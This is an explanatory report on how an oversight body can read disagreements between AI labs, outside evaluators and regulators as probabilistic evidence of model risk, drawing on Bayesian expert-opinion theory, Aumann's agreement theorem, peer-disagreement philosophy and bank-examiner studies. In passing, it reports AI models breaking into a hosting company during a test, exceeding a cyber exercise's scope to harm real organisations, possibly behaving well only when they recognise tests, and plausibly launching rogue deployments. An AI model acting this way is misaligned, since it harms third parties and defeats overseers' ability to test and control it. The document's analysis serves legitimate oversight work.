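# How to treat disagreement among AI labs, regulators and evaluators as evidence about risk

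## Who assesses the risk of an AI model, and what they can see

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish their own judgments of how dangerous those models are. Outside testers and government bodies judge the same models and often disagree with the companies. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported a low risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research and development. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

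A minister, a legislator's staff, a company's safety board or someone else has to decide what to make of a pair of verdicts like that. The oversight body, as this report calls whoever decides, will want to know who the parties are before weighing what they say.

### Labs

In this field, a lab is a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab usually publishes a system card with a new model, a document that describes the model and the tests the lab's staff ran. Some labs now also publish longer risk reports, which cover models that only their own employees use.

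These documents are arguments more than measurements. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its makers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered the right threats. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than staff believe. A reader can accept the overall verdict and still reject several of the claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that what AI companies say about losing control of their models is too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

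A lab sees more of its own models than anyone else can. Its staff have access to the model, the training records and the logs of internal use, and they know about incidents that never reached the press. They see much less of other labs' work. Cotra reports that competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share details in private, so they learn about each other mainly from what each publishes.

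Customers and investors fund the lab, which decides whether to train, release or hold back a model. In most cases the lab also decides what everyone else may look at.

### Evaluators

Evaluators are organisations outside a lab that test its models or review its risk assessment. METR focuses on whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research works on scheming, where a model hides what it is doing, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Evaluators publish test summaries, reviews of lab reports and, more recently, investigations of incidents.

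An evaluator's access can vary widely, even with the same lab in a single autumn. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten business days of access through an API, the remote connection that ordinary software developers use, and ran five tasks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment argument using only the company's internal report. The November review of automated research used a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data.

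Remote testing can be even more limited. Testers told the news site Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they sometimes get days to run tests when they used to get weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap, so they reach the cap before they can finish a large test.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given an evaluator more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one hard to shut down. Nobody could have reached that conclusion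 from a public model alone, because much of it depends on the companies' monitoring.

The newest arrangement is embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a six-person METR team access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such access lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases its case on an accident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Apollo argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose well before there was a finished model to give to outsiders.

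Evaluators' funding varies just as much. Donors fund METR, which refuses payment from AI companies and gifts from the employees of frontier labs, though it does use large amounts of free model access. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. By contrast, Anthropic pays directly for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm and the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist.

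An evaluator has almost no formal power. It can publish, on terms that vary between agreements, or decline to vouch for a claim. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

What an evaluator can find also depends on the job it took on. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI labs, distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own work, assessments that apply the assessor's own methods, and assessments that supply expertise or staff the developer lacks. An evaluator who checks the lab's reasoning against the lab's data may find a bad inference but will probably miss a bad dataset. The Forum adds that the field has no technical standards for these tests, which makes it hard to compare results from different assessors.

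### Governments

Some government bodies test AI models, and others can compel labs to act. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are in the first group. Both depend largely on labs sharing models with them, and neither can block a release.

The institutes have two advantages over a private evaluator. They can draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, and they sometimes get models in a configuration the public never sees. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test. UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and an open internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

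In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI staff judged the science too young for a test to certify that a system is safe. Their lightest tier of automated tests took a few days, and they warned that its accuracy was low. Tests that could support a meaningful conclusion took one to two weeks, and the most thorough took several weeks.

A regulator can require a company to do something, or restrict or block what it does. The Commerce Department administers US export controls, which can reach AI models as well as chips. The EU AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which lets regulators demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines, and order a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Regulators mostly publish rules and decisions rather than estimates of risk, so an oversight body often has to infer a regulator's beliefs from its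 actions.

| Party | Publishes | Can inspect | Paid by | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | System cards, risk reports, incident reports | Nearly everything about their own models, little about rivals' | Customers and investors | Train, release or delay a model; grant or refuse access |
| Evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio) | Test summaries, reviews of lab reports, investigations | What the lab allows, from days of remote testing to near-employee access | Varies: donors at METR, the lab itself at Accenture | Publish, or decline to vouch |
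| Government institutes (UK AISI, the US testing centre) | Test results, incident reports, methods | Models that labs share, sometimes without safeguards; secret intelligence | Taxpayers | Advise |
| Regulators (US Commerce Department, EU AI Office) | Rules, guidance, decisions | What the law entitles them to demand | Taxpayers | Restrict, fine or order withdrawal, depending on the law |

The organizations in the table are less separate than they look. UK AISI helps fund METR, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical advice, so the three may have been talking to each other for months even when their views seem independent.

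### A few terms from probability

Weighing these parties' reports takes five ideas from probability theory. The numbers below are invented.

The *probability of harm* is how likely a particular harm is to occur within a particular period. A 2% chance of a catastrophe within a year means that about two of every 100 situations like this one would lead to that catastrophe within a year.

A *prior* is the probability someone holds before a new report arrives. Suppose an oversight body knows only what earlier models were like, and gives a new model a 10% chance of being high-risk.

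*Odds* express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a report should move those odds:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the risk is high) / P(report, if the risk is low)

If an evaluator raises an alarm for 60% of high-risk models and 10% of low-risk ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 6. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Prior odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the evaluator raised alarms equally often for both kinds of model, the ratio would be 1, and even a strongly worded alarm should not change the oversight body's estimate.

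The 40% is the chance that the model belongs in the high-risk group, not the chance that it causes the catastrophe. Suppose a high-risk model has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe and a low-risk one has a 0.1% chance. Before the alarm, the probability of catastrophe was 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. After the alarm, it is 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. Two people who quote 40% and 2% may therefore agree about the risk and be reporting different quantities.

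*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 10% chance, about five should happen. If 15 happen, this record suggests that the forecaster's "10%" means closer to 30%.

### Disagreement about facts and about what to do

Some disputes are about facts. After the cyber test, Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved the models, or they might have recognised the test. Better experiments could in principle settle the question, and the answer matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test has not become safer.

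Other disputes would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. Suppose a lab and a regulator both put the chance of a serious accident at 1%. The lab thinks the harm from an accident would be 50 times the benefit of the release, so the expected loss is half the benefit and the lab releases the model. The regulator counts harm to people who will never buy the product, and puts the harm at 200 times the benefit. Its expected loss is twice the benefit, so it blocks the release. Neither has made an error about the model, and the block gives the oversight body no new evidence about how dangerous the model is. Cotra expects insiders and outsiders to differ in this way because both would suffer from a catastrophe, but company employees gain far more from going fast.

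Disputes often involve both questions of fact and value judgments. For example, whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold depends partly on how fast the company's research was moving and partly on how early it should be warned.

### Four sources of disagreement

When two parties give different assessments of the same model, there are four places to look for the cause.

Labs and evaluators may have answered different questions. METR's test of Opus 5.5 concerned the speed of AI research at Anthropic. It was not meant to check compliance with any threshold in the company's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Its result can seem to contradict or confirm a lab's statement on either of those subjects without actually doing so.

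The difference may be noise, meaning random variation that would appear even if the parties had the same evidence and aims. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of UK AISI's runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would see no misbehavior about three times in ten, and could honestly report a clean result.

The parties may have different information. For example, one may have read the internal logs while the other has had ten days of API access. This information includes experience, which sets a party's prior. A team that has just investigated a break-in will read an ambiguous log differently from a team that has not.

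Labs, regulators and evaluators may also disagree because their incentives differ. A lab loses revenue when it delays a model, an evaluator that offends a lab may lose access to its models, and an official who allows a disaster will probably face worse consequences than one who blocks something harmless. Even if nobody lies, these incentives can affect which tests people run, which doubtful results they check twice and how they word the summary.

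More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and it makes sense to test them roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest. Comparing two definitions takes an afternoon, whereas showing that a motive biased a judgment is slow and contentious. A charge of bias also means little if the two parties were answering different questions.

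## Why the pattern of opinions is itself evidence

An oversight body may have to act before anyone knows why a lab and an evaluator disagree about a model. Even then, their disagreement can change the probability that the model is dangerous. How much it should change depends on how often the two would disagree in the same way about a harmless model.

### Treating reports as data

In the 1970s, decision analysts proposed treating expert opinions as observations, rather than asking whose to adopt, as people usually do. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) offered the first theory of consulting experts that was wholly consistent with Bayesian probability. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) described an "external approach", which treats the expert only as a source of data. An outside observer starts with their own probability, hears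 what the expert says and updates by Bayes' rule, much as they would after reading a thermometer that they know runs cold.

To use an expert's opinion as evidence, the observer needs to know what the expert tends to say in each state of the world. For a weather forecaster, that means what they tend to say before wet days and before dry ones. The observer's resulting probability can be some distance from the one the forecaster states. In one numerical example from Lindley and colleagues, the observer starts at 50% and regards the forecaster as well informed but too cautious. The observer should then believe 75% when the forecaster says 67%, and 92% when the forecaster says 82%.

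With several parties, the same rule applies to the whole set of reports:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(all the reports, if the risk is high) / P(all the reports, if the risk is low)

In an invented case, an oversight body gives a new model a 5% chance of being high-risk (odds of 1 to 19). The lab rates about 95% of low-risk models and 70% of high-risk ones as "low", so its reassurance is weak evidence. The evaluator objects to 10% of low-risk models and 60% of high-risk ones. The example assumes that, given the true risk, one party's report does not make the other's more likely. Real assessors often break that assumption because they share data and methods.

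Suppose the lab says "low" and the evaluator objects. The probability of that pair of reports is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 if the risk is high, and 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is about 4.4, so the probability of high risk rises from 5% to about 19%. If both parties say "low", the corresponding probabilities are 0.28 and 0.855, and the probability of high risk falls from 5% to about 1.7%.

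With a different evaluator, who objects to 40% of low-risk models and 60% of high-risk ones, the same split has a probability of 0.42 if the risk is high and 0.38 if it is low. The oversight body's estimate then rises only from 5% to 5.5%.

If 50 of 1,000 models are high-risk, each evaluator would disagree with the lab over 21 of them. But the selective evaluator would also disagree with the lab over about 90 of the 950 low-risk models, and the frequent objector over 361. So about 21 of the selective evaluator's 111 disagreements would involve high-risk models, compared with 21 of the frequent objector's 382, even if the two evaluators worded their objections identically.

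| Reports | High-risk probability, selective evaluator | High-risk probability, frequent objector |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "low" | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Lab says "low", evaluator objects | 19% | 5.5% |
| Lab says "high", evaluator does not object | 12% | 17% |
| Lab says "high", evaluator objects | 65% | 32% |

In this example, the probability depends more on the selective evaluator's false alarm rate than on the share of high-risk models it catches. If it objected to 5% of low-risk models instead of 10%, the split would raise the probability to 32%. If it caught 90% of high-risk models instead of 60%, the split would raise it only to 26%. An oversight body with time to learn only one thing about an evaluator should probably learn how often it objects to low-risk models.

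Nobody knows these rates for the real parties. Lindley and colleagues called the difficulty of assessing such quantities the major obstacle to using their method, even though they had in mind weather forecasters, who get feedback every day. Rough ranges can still help. If the selective evaluator's false alarm rate is between 5% and 20%, the probability of high risk given the split is between 10% and 32%. That range is wide, but even its low end is at least double the prior.

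A less obvious difficulty is that an observer's opinion of an expert may depend on the observer's own view of the question, a suggestion Lindley and colleagues credit to Simon French. An official who already believes a model is safe may therefore decide that the evaluator is an alarmist. The official then counts the same belief twice, once in the prior and once in the estimate of the evaluator's false alarm rate. Writing down the rates before reading the reports would prevent this.

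The same reasoning applies to milder disagreements, such as METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. An evaluator could say "plausibly" about many companies that had not crossed their thresholds. The less often METR would say it about labs at that stage, the more an oversight body can learn from METR's view.

### What a lasting disagreement implies

Labs and evaluators, like the oversight body, can learn from the reports. A lab can treat an evaluator's objection as evidence, and the evaluator can treat the lab's reply the same way. If both do this properly, their disagreement should not last long.

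Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start from the same prior and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are *common knowledge*. This holds even if they have quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

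The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge. In each of them the lab's probability is the same, say 2%, whatever private evidence the lab has there, so the probability averaged over all of them is also 2%. If the evaluator's probability is 10% in each of them, the same argument gives an average of 10%. But the parties share a prior, so there is only one average, and it cannot be both 2% and 10%.

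Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made an unknown number of tosses, a report of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four, so one exchange might not be enough. In that case they would have to keep exchanging revised numbers until they agreed.

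Two parties can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Another of Aumann's examples, retold here about an AI model, shows how. There are four equally likely situations, and the model is dangerous in situations 1 and 4. The lab can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. The evaluator can tell only whether it is situation 4. Suppose it is situation 1. The lab knows that it is either situation 1 or 2, so it puts the chance of danger at 50%. The evaluator has ruled out only situation 4, which leaves one dangerous situation in three, so it says 33%. The estimates differ even though each party could have predicted the other's.

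If the lab and the evaluator keep talking, their estimates converge. When the evaluator says 33%, it becomes common knowledge that situation 4 is ruled out. The lab had already ruled it out, so it repeats 50%. In situation 3, the lab would have learned something new from the evaluator's 33% and dropped its own estimate to zero. The evaluator therefore concludes that the situation must be 1 or 2 and moves to 50%.

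A lab's risk report followed by an evaluator's review is roughly the first step of such a conversation, and in public it often stops there. In theory, the conversation need not be long. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two such reasoners can come within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each knows.

Agreement does not guarantee that the shared answer is right. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the number that the parties agree on is also approximately correct. Suppose a lab has two versions of a model, and a safety test counts only if the evaluator tested the version that the lab will release. The lab knows only which version it will release, and the evaluator knows only which one it tested. Each says there is a 50% chance that the test counts. They agree immediately, and repeating their numbers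 would teach them nothing, although together they have enough information to know the answer. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies parties who tell each other only which action they think is best, and proves that the value of reaching agreement can shrink exponentially as the problem requires more communication. Two bodies that exchange only verdicts of "release" or "don't release" are in a similar position.

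Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, reviewed the research that followed Aumann and found that most of his assumptions can be loosened, which brings his result closer to real people. The parties need not be certain that they have understood each other, and if each sees only a small chance of a misunderstanding or a lie, their disagreement should also be small. They need not be perfect reasoners either. Cowen and Hanson argue that a company full of biased employees could still issue rational statements if its chief executive treated what they said as data and corrected for their biases. Two such companies would not knowingly disagree.

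The common prior is the assumption that cannot be loosened. People with different priors can disagree forever even if they update correctly, and economists and philosophers dispute which differences in priors are reasonable. Cowen and Hanson think most lasting disagreements come from people's prior belief that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticize this kind of self-favouring belief in others while holding it themselves. Cowen and Hanson call this inconsistency dishonest, but they do not mean that the parties are lying.

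That diagnosis rests partly on an impression that almost any two people in contact would find that they persistently disagree. Cowen and Hanson admit this is hard to verify. Aumann had suggested a more charitable explanation, that people who respect each other may still suspect systematic biases in each other's reasoning. A related result is more useful to an oversight body. Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that two people with a common prior cannot publicly predict in which direction one will disagree with the other. If an evaluator publishes an estimate and everyone already knows that the lab's reply will be lower, either the evaluator and the lab don't share a prior or they aren't both learning from each other's estimates. If the reply would be lower whatever the true risk, the fact that it is lower is no evidence about the model.

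A disagreement that survives a thorough exchange has only a few possible explanations. The parties may have started with different priors, they may not have shared all their information, or at least one of them may be reasoning badly or not saying what it believes.

Labs keep so much confidential that unshared information could nearly always explain a disagreement between a lab and an outside evaluator. One report and one critical review therefore do not show that either side is irrational. The evidence for irrationality gets stronger as the evaluator's access improves. If a team with almost an employee's access spends months inside a lab and still puts some risk at five times the lab's figure, missing information is a much weaker explanation, and the oversight body would do well to ask both sides what they believed before they examined the evidence.

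### Whether the parties should move toward each other

Aumann's reasoners are ideal, but philosophers have asked what fallible people should do when an *epistemic peer*, someone equally capable who has studied the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, names the two main camps. On conciliatory views, people should revise their opinions substantially in many of these cases, while steadfast views more readily allow them to keep their confidence.

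Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) contains the best-known case for conciliation. Two friends work out in their heads how much each person owes for a restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times and have been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks it clear that each should become less confident in their own answer and more confident in the other's. He also thinks, though he grants this is less obvious, that each should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

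Christensen's example of two doctors is closer to a dispute about risk. They examine the same patient and consider two theories of the illness, one simpler and the other a better fit to the data. One doctor gives the simpler theory a 65% probability and the other gives it 35%, because they weigh simplicity and fit differently. If the simpler theory is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that the first doctor cannot consistently say, "Your reading is just as well supported as mine, but I'm prescribing on mine." The doctor has to find something wrong with the colleague's weighting or move toward the colleague's view. By the same argument, a lab that concedes an evaluator's reading is equally reasonable should not release a model as though only its own reading counted.

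*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) gives a more general argument. Suppose that whenever you disagree with a peer, you are 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, with no outside check on any of them, you would conclude that you had been right in about 70 and were clearly the better judge. But you have learned only that the two of you disagree a lot, and Elga considers it absurd to treat that as evidence of your own superiority. A lab makes this mistake if it dismisses an evaluator because the evaluator "keeps getting things wrong", when the only sign of error is that the evaluator keeps disagreeing with the lab.

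The main steadfast rival in Elga's paper is the *right-reasons view*, which he traces to a 2005 article by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Suppose the evidence strongly supports a claim, and one person sees this while another misreads the evidence. On this view, the first person may stand firm and the second should switch, because only the first has responded to the evidence correctly, however similar their situations feel to them.

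This advice is hard for the parties to follow, since each believes they got it right. It is more useful to an oversight body that can check the evidence. If an evaluator objects that a lab's staff miscounted incidents in a log, an official can recount them, and it then hardly matters which party is generally the better judge. If the objection is that a model may be hiding its abilities, few officials could settle it by reading the evidence, so most have to rely on what they know about the parties.

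Labs and evaluators are seldom peers, and the two camps handle this differently. Christensen regards many unequal cases as easy. If you remember eating bacon and eggs this morning, you can ignore a friend who thinks you probably had cereal, and you can discount a parent's view of their own child's violin playing. Under Elga's rule, which covers superiors and inferiors as well as peers, your confidence that you are right when an advisor disagrees should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in that kind of disagreement. If you thought your friend reasoned badly in hot weather and would be the mistaken one in 80% of your disputes then, you should be 80% confident that you are right in such a dispute. The right-reasons view needs no separate rule for unequal parties, because only correct reading of the evidence counts.

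Elga's rule also prevents the mistake of reading "equal weight" as a 50% chance that each party is right. Suppose a lab and an evaluator each give the correct verdict on 80% of high-risk models and 80% of low-risk ones, and only 5% of models are high-risk. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator will flag and the lab will clear eight high-risk models and 152 low-risk ones. The evaluator is right in eight of these 160 cases, or 5%, so the two reports cancel out and leave the prior unchanged. An official who settled on 50% because the parties were equally accurate would overestimate the risk tenfold. To get the right answer from Elga's rule, the official has to include the fact that the evaluator was the one who raised the alarm among the circumstances of the dispute.

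An obvious objection to conciliation is that it seems to require giving up one's opinion on everything controversial. Elga replies that people rarely regard their opponents as peers on controversial matters. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those related questions too. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it, so conciliation does not require her to change her view.

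Disputes over whether a model has dangerous hidden aims look more like Ann and Beth's dispute than like the restaurant bill. A lab and an evaluator who disagree about that are likely to disagree also about whether the tests would reveal such aims and whether training removes them. Each can judge the other wrong on all of these questions and then feel entitled to ignore the objection. Elga's reply may excuse the parties, but it does not help the oversight body, which would be adopting one side's assessment of the other. Christensen traces conciliatory views partly to the idea that one should judge the other party independently of one's own reasoning about the disputed matter. An oversight body can meet that standard more easily than the parties can, by rating them on questions outside the dispute, preferably ones that events have since answered.

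Critics have also found technical problems. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) argue that the most obvious ways of making "equal weight" precise conflict with Bayesian principles. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that conciliatory views can give incoherent advice about disagreement, because someone who meets a steadfast peer would have to become less conciliatory. He proposes giving ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. These problems matter less to an oversight body, which can estimate the likelihoods of the reports directly and does not need a general rule for splitting the difference.

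### When dissent strengthens a consensus

The disagreement discussed so far has been about the question at issue, but parties who agree on that question may still disagree about related ones. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that this should make us trust them more, though people often trust them less. His example is climate science, where sceptics cited a dispute over whether warming had paused as a reason to doubt that humans cause warming at all. Scientists sometimes also worry that disagreement will make people trust them less. Dellsén cites a historical study of a panel of geneticists who reported on atomic radiation in 1956 and withheld many of their disagreements, apparently for fear of losing authority.

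Dellsén compares two explanations of a consensus. Under *Critical Evaluation*, the experts examined the evidence critically or independently, and it convinced them. Under *Crowd Psychology*, they followed their peers or some authority. Both explain the agreement equally well. But if the same experts disagree about related questions, Crowd Psychology doesn't easily explain why they did not follow each other there too.

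The probabilistic version has the same form as the lab and evaluator example. Disagreement on the neighbouring questions makes it more likely that the evidence justifies the consensus if, and only if:

P(disagreement elsewhere, if the consensus is justified) > P(disagreement elsewhere, if it is not)

Suppose that 70% of justified consensuses come with open disputes on related questions, but only 35% of unjustified ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a layperson who was 60% confident that the evidence justified the consensus should become 75% confident on learning of such disputes. Dellsén thinks it reasonable to assume that these disputes are more common around justified consensuses, because groups that agree on unjustified theories probably agree too easily in general. He does not claim that this always holds.

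METR and Anthropic agree about the risk from automated research but disagree about the early warning threshold. If METR were simply following Anthropic, it would probably have accepted both judgments, so their disagreement about the threshold is some reason to take their agreement about the risk more seriously.

Dellsén (2021) argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that, for a layperson, a consensus with some dissenters on the same question is often stronger evidence than unanimity. His example is the roughly 97% of climate scientists who accept that humans contribute to warming. If 100 experts judged independently and each had a 97% chance of accepting a well-supported theory, all 100 would accept it only about one time in 20. Unanimity in a group that size therefore suggests that something besides independent judgment influenced the experts.

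This second argument mostly fails for AI because there are so few assessors. If four independent assessors each had a 97% chance of accepting a sound conclusion, all four would accept it 89% of the time, so their unanimity would not be suspicious. A single objection would be a quarter of the available expert opinion, and an oversight body should not treat it as a reason to trust the other three.

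Dellsén's argument about neighbouring questions holds up better when there are few parties, but he restricts it to factual questions within a single field. Physicists do not make their physics more credible by disagreeing about the existence of God. Likewise, disagreement over how much risk society should accept does not make a shared estimate of that risk more credible. The argument also supports only the claim that the experts' available evidence justifies their conclusion. If several evaluators worked from the same lab report, they could argue about its reasoning and still share any error in its data.

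A more serious problem is that experts may think freely about some questions and defer on others. Dellsén replies that this explanation is more complicated, since it has to include why experts deferred on one question and not the rest. AI evaluators have an obvious reason to do so, because their access depends on the lab's goodwill. An evaluator might dispute a threshold or a method but leave the main verdict alone. Disagreement over details would then be just as common whether or not the evidence justified the verdict, so it would not support the verdict. An evaluator shows its independence better if it has also contradicted a lab on a question that mattered to the lab as much as the verdict did.

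## Whether disagreement predicted trouble in other fields

Labs and evaluators have published rival assessments of AI models for only a few years, too short a time to tell how often disputes come before accidents. Bank supervisors, credit raters and economic forecasters have disagreed among themselves for decades, and researchers have studied whether those disagreements predicted trouble.

### Bank examiners who took turns

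Many US banks have state charters, which means they answer to both the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners visit each bank, review its loans and rate its condition from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many of the banks rated 1 or 2, usually switching every 12 or 18 months.

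This rotation makes their ratings unusually easy to compare because it follows a fixed schedule, so a bank's health does not determine who examines it next. If banks chose their examiners, weak banks might look for lenient ones, and nobody could tell whether ratings differed because of the examiners or the banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the schedule to compare ratings at 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis, and reports a check that supports treating examiner assignment as close to random.

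Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. On average, federal examiners rated the same bank about a tenth of a point worse than state examiners did, which is about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's rating over time. The gap was widest in the score for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

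Agarwal and colleagues averaged the past gaps between each bank's federal and state ratings, then tested whether that average predicted the bank becoming a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5. A bank whose average gap was one standard deviation wider (roughly the typical distance from the mean) was 40% more likely to become one. The average likelihood was 2.8% per quarter, so after a 40% increase it would still be only about 3.9%.

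The 40% figure is adjusted for the bank's past ratings. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect of the gap was about twice as large, so roughly half of what the disagreement seemed to predict was visible in the ratings themselves. A gap predicted later trouble only when the federal examiners were tougher than the state examiners.

The main weakness of this result is that supervisors decide which banks count as problem banks. An examiner who takes a harsh view of a bank this year may rate it 4 next year for the same reasons, and the first rating will seem to have predicted the second. Actual failures would be a better test, but there were too few to study bank by bank. Across states, the gap was wider where more banks failed, but that relationship disappeared when the researchers controlled for other signs of distress, including each state's share of problem banks. Failures and problem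 banks tend to occur in the same places, so this does not rule out a link between the gap and failures, but it leaves no separate evidence of one.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further assumptions to interpret these patterns as cause and effect. In their 2013 abstract, they wrote that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, but they changed this to "may adversely impact" in the abstract of the published *Inconsistent Regulators*.

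CSBS (2012), the state supervisors' professional association, objected strongly to an earlier draft. It argued that state and federal examiners confer regularly, so their ratings are not independent, and that a bank can deteriorate between two visits, so a downgrade does not show that the previous rating was wrong. Deterioration between visits is a good reason not to read much into any one downgrade. It explains much less of the average gap, because the schedule should not send federal examiners to banks just as they get worse. Conferring would probably make the ratings more alike, so it cannot easily explain the gap either.

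CSBS also makes a more serious complaint, that regulators never classed any of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in the crisis as problem banks. Those banks were outside the study's sample, but if CSBS is right, anyone relying on problem status can miss the failures that matter most.

It is also unclear what the 40% measures. Agarwal and colleagues think the gap reflects lenient examiners putting off corrections that tougher ones would have demanded. If so, the disagreement helped cause the trouble. But a weak local economy could produce the same pattern. State examiners were especially lenient relative to federal ones where unemployment was high, and banks there are more likely to get into trouble whoever examines them.

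The figure may also be too low. During periods of federal supervision, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans, which suggests that they were fixing problems. If a bank fixes its problems because a tough examiner warned it, the bank survives and the warning looks like a false alarm. The same will happen with AI whenever a lab adds a safeguard because an evaluator objected.

### Split credit ratings

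Experts may disagree about something because it is hard to assess, whether or not it is dangerous. Morgan (2002), in *Rating Banks*, studied bonds that Moody's and S&P, the two main US credit rating agencies, graded differently. He treated these split ratings as a sign that outsiders cannot easily see a borrower's risks.

In the April 2000 draft, Morgan compared the agencies' first ratings of 7,862 bonds that US firms issued between 1983 and 1993. After adjusting for each bond's average rating, size and maturity, he found that the agencies were about 18 percentage points more likely to disagree about a bank's bond than about another firm's. Yet they considered the banks fairly safe, and rated their bonds almost two notches better than average.

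The banks' assets help explain why. Among 532 bonds from 96 banking groups, the agencies disagreed more when a bank held more of its assets in loans or trading positions. Outsiders cannot examine every loan, and traders can change their positions faster than outsiders can follow. The agencies disagreed less about banks with more capital to absorb losses.

When the agencies split, Moody's was also usually the tougher one, and the difference was larger for banks. Morgan explains this with a model in which each agency estimates a bond's chance of default and chooses a cutoff between a good grade and a bad one. An agency that worries more about overrating a bond than underrating it picks a stricter cutoff. When the estimates become less certain, it makes the cutoff stricter still, while an agency that worries equally about both mistakes leaves its cutoff unchanged. The gap between their cutoffs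 therefore widens, even if neither agency has information the other lacks.

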